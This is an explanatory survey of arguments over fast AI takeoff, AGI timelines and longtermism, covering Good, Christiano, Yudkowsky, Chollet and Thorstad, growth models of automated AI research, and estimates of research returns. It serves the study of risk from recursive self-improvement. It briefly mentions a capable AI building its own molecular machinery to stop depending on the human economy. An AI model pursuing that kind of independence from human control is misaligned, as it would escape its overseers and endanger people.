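# Objections to fast takeoff, short AI timelines and longtermist reasoning

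## The three claims and who disputes them

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. People who consider it urgent often rely on three claims. The first, fast takeoff, is that once AI roughly matches human ability, it will help to build its own successors and far surpass people within months. The second, short timelines, is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, is only years away. The third, longtermism, is the moral view that improving the long-run future is a key priority, so a catastrophe is worse the more future generations it would prevent from existing. Many machine learning researchers reject at least one of these claims.

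The three claims support the case for urgency in different ways, and an objection to one does not refute the others. Short timelines leave researchers few years to prepare. Fast takeoff removes the chance to learn from mistakes on moderately capable systems before much stronger ones arrive. Under longtermism, even a small chance of extinction can outweigh large present benefits.

Someone might expect AGI in 2030, for example, and still expect the climb from there to vastly superhuman AI to take fifteen years, because each step needs new chips and long experiments. "Slow takeoff" refers to the speed of that climb, not the time until AGI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a leading defender of slow takeoff, thinks that AI well short of AGI will already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives, so he expects large effects earlier than a believer in fast takeoff would. Long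 timelines are also compatible with fast takeoff. A researcher who thinks AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet may expect it in 2070 and an intelligence explosion the year after.

People can also worry about an AI catastrophe without accepting longtermism. About eight billion people are alive, so a one per cent chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Several dangers short of extinction would also harm people now living. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. Six feared that whoever first automates AI research would gain lasting power over everyone else, and six feared for jobs or human relevance. Conversely, a longtermist may think that engineered pandemics are a greater threat than AI and that AGI is far off.

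People tend to hold the beliefs about speed and dates together. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes three beliefs common among people who work on AI safety: AI will automate most AI development within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and the world will change radically soon after. None of these beliefs concerns the far future. Williams leans towards the sceptics, among whom he counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, but he finds no conclusive argument against the three beliefs. He thinks the sceptics' best arguments concern only how fast and how far AI will go, and don't show that believers are wrong about the direction.

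### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the speed claim its classic form. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many later writers date to 1965, reasoned as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
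3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

The argument is fairly safe through the third step. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, and it surpasses them at design, so it should be able to improve on what they made, unless they had already reached some ceiling. The move from "could design even better machines" to "explosion" is weaker, because an explosion depends on the size of the improvements and the time between them, and Good's definition specifies neither.

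Good's first three steps are consistent with very different patterns of growth. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the next gain is 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine is always better than the one before, but ability levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. If instead every generation gains 10 per cent and takes a year, ability compounds at a constant 10 per cent a year, which eventually produces large gains. If each generation gains 10 per cent but takes nine tenths as long as the one before, the times (1 year, 0.9, 0.81 and so on) add up to ten years, even though there are infinitely many generations.

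Good had made the same leap in an earlier paper (1962). He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one like a human baby, then for a little more money a baby Newton, which its makers would educate and ask to design a larger and more economical machine. At that stage, he wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". As in the later paper, he wrote "unquestionably" without giving a reason. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) pick out this step in the later paper and reply that no explosion need follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of some other input. Whether the process accelerates depends on how strongly each gain in ability feeds into the next, which economists can define and try to measure.

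### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. The literature has no agreed boundary between fast and slow takeoff, but for comparing the arguments it is simplest to call a takeoff fast if it lasts months or less and slow if it lasts years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, used stricter terms. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, summarises them as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, for a limit of "weeks or less". Luuk himself counts anything from months to years as slow. An eight-month takeoff is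 therefore fast by the working definition used here, moderate by Bostrom's and slow by Luuk's, and someone who rejects a takeoff lasting days may still accept one lasting months.

Christiano proposed in 2018 to judge takeoff speed by economic growth rather than by the machines themselves. On his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas the world economy now grows at roughly 3 per cent and takes more than twenty years to double. Even a takeoff that counts as slow on this test would therefore be an unprecedented upheaval.

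Christiano expects slow takeoff because a worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and a worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. The worse version should therefore come first and show up in output. He thinks this pattern has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The best counter-argument he knows of is the comparison of humans with chimpanzees. If an almost-AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use until some last improvement made it enormously powerful. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for anything like scientific ability, whereas developers will be working hard to make their almost-AGI useful. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his long dispute with Yudkowsky, he still gave fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

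One drawback of measuring takeoff by output is that an AI system might do irreversible damage, or make its owners too powerful to challenge, before the growth figures change. Christiano's test can also class a takeoff as slow when AI capabilities jump quickly. Suppose that ordinary AI doubles world output between 2030 and 2034, and that in 2035 a new system goes from human level to far beyond it in three weeks. That takeoff would count as slow, even though alignment researchers would have only three weeks to react.

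### What counts as recursive self-improvement

People on both sides say that recursive self-improvement would drive takeoff, but Cunningham and colleagues complain that the term is used in several inconsistent ways. In its loosest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology since the dawn of humanity. In a much narrower sense, it covers only technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Other writers use it to mean the acceleration itself, which Cunningham and colleagues prefer to call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

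Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in his own name, made a related distinction in November 2026 between weak and strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input to making better versions of itself. Iron tools, for example, helped smiths make more and better iron, and railways carried the materials for further railways. Strong recursion would require a technology that plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. These two terms match the loose sense and full automation fairly well, but they do not capture acceleration, which can come with either or neither. An AI industry that still depends on people might speed up sharply, as Ball allows for the coming year or so, and a fully automated one might slow down if each discovery made the next much harder.

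METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had unusually deep access to Anthropic, a leading AI company, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. As CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports, METR estimated that the company's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in these results and almost none of strong recursion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the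 acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The two readings are compatible, because Ball is asking who does the research and Cotra is asking how fast it progresses.

"Intelligence explosion" is just as ambiguous. It most usefully means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical extreme where capabilities go to infinity in finite time, as in the example with the shrinking generations. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a milder definition, in which AI develops better AI, faster and better each time, so that capabilities grow exponentially and the process eventually needs no human intervention. This definition doesn't require capabilities to become infinite or to grow within a set period. The same person can consistently accept an explosion under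 one of these definitions and deny it under another.

### What researchers told their interviewers

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Two earlier interview studies on automating AI research had eight and five participants. Seven of the 25 came from a search for authors who had written on self-improvement or built tools for AI-assisted research, eight from relevant workshops at two large machine learning conferences, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI) and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

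Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify every other danger by speeding up progress in all areas. In 17, participants worried that regulation, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only two participants clearly dismissed the premise that AI systems could improve themselves recursively.

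Scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds was nevertheless widespread, appearing in 16 transcripts. Participants discussed computing power as a constraint in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the former to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI system can produce any number of bad ones.

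The claims seem partly independent, since people can doubt explosive growth and still worry about automated research. Of the 25 people in the group, 20 ranked automated research among the gravest risks and 16 doubted explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. One doctoral student's view was close to a slow takeoff that starts soon. The student thought that current language models could not produce paradigm-shifting ideas, but expected AI to be making non-trivial contributions to AI research within a year or two.

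Opinion also differed by workplace. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Most of those who expressed little concern but didn't rule the scenario out were academics. There were exceptions in both groups. A professor said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a company scientist expected the change to be gradual and rejected the idea that someone would suddenly get it to work one day.

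Company researchers and academics each offered explanations for the other side's views. Company researchers said that they had watched progress from the inside and had seen earlier objections fail one after another. One thought that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, and another found academics less well informed about it than many politicians. University participants said that their discipline has a history of decades of unkept promises and a peer review system that rewards criticism. A doctoral student said that raising an intelligence explosion there risks a reputation as "a bit of a crackpot". The more sceptical participants added that AI companies answer to investors and so have a motive to exaggerate. Company researchers conceded a selection effect, since firm believers tend to leave academia for the companies. Experience with unreleased systems helps researchers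 judge how fast those systems improve, and a financial stake is a reason to discount their judgement, but neither shows whether research returns will hold up.

The counts cannot be used to estimate what AI researchers in general believe. About 14 per cent of those invited took part, the sample was not random, and every recruitment route favoured people who already had some interest in the topic. A training programme for alignment researchers funded the work, and some participants were recruited through its professional network. Field developed the interview codes alone, with no second coder to check agreement, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants into the categories used in several of the charts. Field and colleagues do not claim to show a consensus and present the results as a snapshot, which now predates more than a year of fast progress. The large surveys of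 researchers are a better guide to the spread of opinion on dates. The interviews provide no evidence about views on longtermism, since none of the 14 core questions was about how much the far future matters.

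## Chollet's argument that intelligence cannot explode

Good's argument treats intelligence as something a machine has by itself and can raise by redesigning itself. François Chollet, the software engineer who created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, attacked that picture in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Two replies followed in December of that year. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017); MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) responded on his blog and agreed with rather more of it. Chollet's argument has five premises:

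1. Intelligence is always specialised. A mind solves the kinds of problem that its body and environment present, so there is no such thing as general intelligence.
2. A person's surroundings, and not their brain, now limit what they can achieve.
3. Most human intelligence lies outside brains, in language, books, computers and the rest of culture.
4. No human has designed a mind greater than their own. Only civilisation as a whole could do it, and a superhuman AI would be no more able to do it alone than a person is.
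5. Systems that improve themselves run into new bottlenecks. Science consumes exponentially growing resources and still advances at a roughly steady rate.

Chollet has to rule out two ways an explosion could happen. A single AI might redesign itself, or a whole society of people and machines might speed itself up. He answers the first possibility with his claim about lone designers and the second with the record of science.

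### Whether intelligence can be general

Chollet's argument that intelligence is specialised starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem, including those with no pattern. He adds that octopuses and humans are each good at being what they are, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would last more than a few days.

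Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it irrelevant, because the real world is full of patterns. His example is a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time. A predictor with that figure built in is ideal for this coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession starts without the figure. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads in a row. Within a couple of hundred flips it does about as well as the built-in predictor, and it can also learn to predict a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. But Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads if the flips repeat the sequence heads, tails, tails, while a person soon predicts every flip. Generality therefore comes in degrees, even though none of these predictors would beat guesswork on a fair coin.

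The theorem does not rule out a system that beats humans at everything humans care about. Curing diseases and designing chips belong to a tiny, highly patterned subset of all possible problems, and a system could surpass people throughout that subset while doing no better than chance on random noise. Chollet's later work also allows for such a system. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. He proposed benchmarking general AI against human intelligence, and built the ARC tests for that purpose. On this definition no mind is intelligent at everything, but one can be more intelligent than another over a stated range.

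The remaining premise is that any mind needs some experience before it can handle a new situation. Yudkowsky accepts this but asks why it should need a lot. His favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached a far superhuman level at Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying any human games. But Go is an unusually easy case, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine the winner immediately, whereas a drug trial or a large training run takes much longer to produce a result.

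### A gifted child without human culture

Chollet argues that intelligence depends heavily on surroundings, and points to children who grew up in the wild and could never learn language afterwards. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes. He also observes that people with exceptionally high IQs do not solve major problems or control their circumstances in proportion to their IQs. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he said that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that many equally able people never meet such a problem at the right time.

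A child with the makings of a great physicist will do no physics if she grows up without language, books or tools, and neither will a chimpanzee raised in a physicist's house with a full library. Achievement depends on both the brain and the culture, so the child's failure doesn't show which of the two it would be more useful to improve. An AI system also isn't in the child's position, because its developers train it on a large part of what people have written down.

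Yudkowsky adds that human infants have always grown up among other humans, so there was no selection pressure for genes to encode what the surroundings reliably supplied. The fact that evolution produced no mind able to develop alone is therefore weak evidence that engineers couldn't build one.

Barak finds the evidence from IQ more persuasive than Yudkowsky does. He agrees that people who changed history seldom did it by intelligence alone, and mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. Yudkowsky answers that human beings differ very little from one another. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, and it had the same basic design as everyone else's. Nobody could have learned from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would walk on the Moon. This refutes the idea that human geniuses mark the upper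 limit, but it doesn't establish how much power a much greater mind would have.

Chollet also claims that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky supposes that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for their experiments. He thinks making the computers a thousand times faster instead would speed up progress by a factor of five at most. If these guesses are anywhere near right, brains are a serious bottleneck. The guesses also partly support Chollet, since the rest of the system would cancel most of the researchers' thousandfold advantage.

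### A civilisation and the machine it builds

Chollet argues that if a single human could design an intelligence, someone among the billions who have lived would already have done it. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* objected that the same reasoning would count against solving any unsolved problem, and would have counted against building the first aeroplane.

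The same part of the essay makes a better argument, about a hypothetical machine that is cleverer than any human but that no human could have built alone. Thousands of specialists designed it, using chips, software and theories that millions of others had produced. The machine can surpass each of these people and still fall far short of what they did together. Good's inference that it could design a better machine because it surpasses any one human is therefore less safe than it looks.

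Enough machines would close the gap. Suppose 10,000 people built the first one and it does the work of 20. A single copy adds 0.2 per cent to the workforce, but a hundred thousand copies do the work of two million people, or 200 times the original team. One brain's failure to design a greater mind is therefore almost no evidence about what many copies could do, and Chollet's own view that civilisations succeed where individuals fail suggests they could do a lot. Barak similarly argues that a simulated population of average humans, if it were larger and faster than ours, would speed up scientific discovery. However, he expects the actual acceleration to come from steadily better tools, not from simulated people.

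Copies might not combine as well as the arithmetic implies. In *Rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper he wrote with Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini imagines duplicating Ava, a talented machine learning researcher. A company that hires more people has to accept weaker candidates, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can retrain in a different speciality. A commenter replied that a few copies might add up, but that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between different people. Yudkowsky thinks that humans combine badly. In a game played over the internet, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents led by four chess masters. But a chess team has to choose one move at a time, while much of research divides into parts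 that different people can work on simultaneously.

The civilisation also supplies the machine's electricity, metals and factories. Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. He notes that economic growth has sharply accelerated before, but recent trends in growth and computer hardware make him sceptical. Yudkowsky answers that a sufficiently capable AI could stop depending on the human economy by designing proteins and using them to build its own molecular machinery. That reply assumes the AI is already very capable, so it does not explain how AI gets through the earlier stages, when it still needs human factories.

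### Bottlenecks and the pace of science

Chollet's essay contains the stronger of two versions of his last premise, that no complex real-world system can keep multiplying by a constant factor. Yudkowsky correctly replied that a graph of world output refutes this. Output has compounded for a long time because people kept finding ways around shortages.

The weaker version concerns science. In AI Podcast's *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet cited work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of past discoveries. The total significance per year was roughly flat across physics, biology and medicine, although the number of scientists had grown exponentially. Chollet explained that easy discoveries run out, training takes longer, and larger communities spend more effort on communication. He compared science to a device whose engine pushes harder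 the faster it goes, until air resistance holds it to a top speed. He called this an intuition, not a proof.

Chollet's two critics disagree about whether scientific progress has accelerated. Barak thinks it has, because science improves its own tools. Quantum physics, for example, helps people build computers, which in turn help people do physics. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent progress has been steady, but blames human bureaucracies and brains. Every new scientist has to learn the subject from scratch, whereas one AI system can copy another's knowledge. Expert ratings alone cannot settle the question, because "significance" has no fixed unit and a panel may not judge a discovery from 1920 and one from 1990 by the same standard.

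Even perfectly steady progress would not show that AI research cannot accelerate. Suppose that each step takes twice as much research effort as the one before. If the workforce doubles every decade, science advances by about one step a decade, which is the pattern Chollet describes. Suppose instead that each step directly enlarges the workforce by making AI researchers cheaper and better. If a step triples the effective workforce, the next step takes two thirds as long and progress speeds up. If it increases the workforce by only half, the next step takes a third longer and progress slows down. The historical record is consistent with both cases, because human scientists' discoveries never enlarged their own workforce in this way.

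The same question applies to current AI. Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) mentions critics of METR's findings on Anthropic who observed that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. That would fit Chollet's pattern of rising resources behind modest gains, although it doesn't show how much of the gains came from computing power and how much from AI assistance.

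### Thorstad's version

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a case against the explosion that needs none of Chollet's claims about what intelligence is. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. His target is a hypothesis with three parts:

- The quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents, through their improvement of themselves.
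- It grows at an accelerating rate for a sustained period.
- The growth lasts until there is a fundamental break in human history, with humanity's fate in the hands of agents orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people.

Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years. Many advocates of an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity would reach infinity at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad warns against extending such curves. In a well-known 1960 model, world population reached infinity in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion.

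Chollet calls the hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence. This is fair for the hypothesis as he states it, because it becomes less likely with each extra factor of ten it predicts and the longer it requires acceleration to continue. It is less fair to someone who expects only a few years of very fast progress.

Thorstad then gives four reasons to doubt that growth would last. First, good ideas become harder to find, and he attributes this to the problems themselves, so it would slow artificial researchers as well as human ones. Second, bottlenecks limit overall speed. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Third, energy, money and the size of atoms limit hardware. Fourth, intelligence seems to grow much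 more slowly than the computing power behind it. Transistors per chip rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Some of these reasons have less force against a fast takeoff than against an unlimited one. A tenfold speed-up would still fit five years of progress into six months. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that a physical limit can be finite and still very high, as with the temperature of a supernova. Thorstad also cites work showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad can fairly ask his opponents for a measure of intelligence that supports an explosion,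 but his own choice of measure is open to the same challenge.

Thorstad's criticism of the positive arguments for an intelligence explosion is stronger. The philosopher David Chalmers assumed that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that one comparison from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the gains will stay proportionate through many later rounds.

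Bostrom set the rate of improvement equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, the rate of improvement is proportional to I², so each doubling takes half as long as the one before and growth is hyperbolic. Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on the history of computer hardware, assuming that roughly constant effort had produced regular doublings. But the research effort behind those doublings had grown enormously, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

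The best reply is to give up the most extreme claim. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI abilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. If AI went from human level to well beyond it in a year and then stalled for decades, the singularity hypothesis as Thorstad defines it would be false, but alignment researchers would still have had only a year. Thorstad can answer that a smaller jump makes catastrophe harder to establish, because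 such systems would have less power over people and their rivals would have more time to catch up.

Chollet's claims that intelligence is specialised and that much of it lies in culture are mainly conceptual. One can accept both and still expect an explosion among many machines that share a culture. Chollet is right that no lone human has designed a mind greater than their own, but he draws the wrong conclusion from it. Testing his claims about surroundings and bottlenecks requires measuring how much faster AI research goes when the number of researchers grows but computing power does not, how well copies of an AI work together, and whether each advance adds more research capacity than the next one requires. Thorstad's doubts about growth depend on the same quantities.

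## Diminishing returns in AI research

The idea that discoveries get harder as a field matures was part of this debate long before Thorstad's paper. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves called this the "complexity brake" in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that the more closely scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so each further step takes more work. Their main example was the human brain, which they thought people would have to understand in detail before they could build a machine as intelligent. AI developers have since made a lot of progress without that understanding, by training large networks on huge amounts of data. But finding better ways to train these networks could still become harder over time.

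### How fast ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across many industries, products and firms. It treats a field's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and finds that effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. For example, sustaining Moore's Law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of the study as in the early 1970s. Asterisk's essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the paper's general conclusion but calls the chip example perhaps its most compelling evidence.

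Ideas can get much harder to find and still not get harder fast enough to prevent an explosion. Over the period in question, chip density doubled a little over twenty times, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore bought about five doublings of density. If chips could have done the research themselves, with twice the density supplying twice the researchers, progress would have sped up enormously. They couldn't, so firms had to keep hiring. (The measure of effort in this case comes from research spending, which also pays for equipment, so the return on extra people alone was lower.)

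### A growth model for automated research

To apply the same reasoning to AI, economists have adapted a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI developers can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and let L be research effort. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the model is:

growth rate of A = L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve.

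The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research effort. When A grows at a steady rate, the growth in L exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This means r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, and researchers can estimate it by comparing the two growth rates in historical data.

L depends on how many researchers a company hires until AI does all the research, and after that it depends on A. If better software halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the company can run twice as many on the same chips. L then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and each improvement makes the next one come faster, but if r is below 1, progress slows down.

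Suppose λ = 1 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. With r = 0.7, β is about 1.43, and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5, β is about 0.67, and each doubling takes 0.79 times as long.

| r | First three doublings | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten, a gain of about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1 and 10.9 months | 87 months | 27 years |
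| 1 | 6, 6 and 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months | 23 days | 26 months |

Taken literally, the series for r = 1.5 implies infinitely many doublings in about 29 months, because each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before and the total is 6/(1 − 0.79). The thirty-first doubling would take about four hours, although a large training run can now last three months or more. The equation must therefore stop holding before the 29 months are up, either because r drops below 1 as software approaches its physical limits or because the model omits something that takes time. It could still be roughly accurate for the first several doublings, which would be enough for a fast takeoff.

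### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, were more cautious about the evidence. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. But the 90 per cent intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last is wholly above 1. With λ = 1, the lowest r in the widest interval would make each doubling take three times as long as the one before, and the highest would make it take about two thirds as long.

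Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what the central estimates would mean for the speed of progress. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the growth rate of A rises as A^0.39.
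2. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long.
3. A tenfold growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
4. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Starting from there, nine doublings take about 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes that AI already does all the research, that r stays constant, and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power or data, slows progress.

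The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, whereas Jones's model normally limits λ to 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. With the same r but λ = 1, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17, and with λ = 0.5 it would take nearly four years. So r determines whether automated research accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly.

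Chan and colleagues also discuss why estimates of r could be too high or too low. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some software improvements pay off mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power than when they train with little. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may therefore have depended on new chips, in which case r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues partly answer this concern by suggesting that developers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to keep scaling, and might find different ones if they had to work with a fixed supply of chips.

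Other omissions would push r up. Most estimates cover only the first and largest stage of training and leave out later improvements, including better tools for the finished AI to use. The model also counts researchers without accounting for how good they are. If many mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, software that makes AI researchers cleverer is worth more than software that only makes them cheaper to run.

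The measure of research effort is also crude. Ho and Whitfill count the people who published papers in a subfield. This misses ideas from neighbouring fields, which could have grown faster or slower than the subfield. Economists have tested such models on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, so applying them to millions of AI researchers is a large extrapolation.

Automation could bring a burst of progress even if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies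 employ thousands. This assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's systems. Even if r were 0.7, a workforce of that size might make a lot of progress in its first year before slowing down.

### How strong the loop is now

Full automation has not happened, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present, partly human loop is strong enough to accelerate by itself. They break it into three links and multiply their strengths together:

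- How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. They put this return at about 1, because estimates have both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs roughly tripling every year.
- How much better algorithms raise AI capabilities. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about 4.5 points.
- How much more research gets done when capabilities rise, about which there is almost no direct evidence.

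Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the product of the three factors exceeds 1, so doubling algorithmic efficiency must at least double research effort. Doubling efficiency adds only about 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8.

They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely an overestimate.

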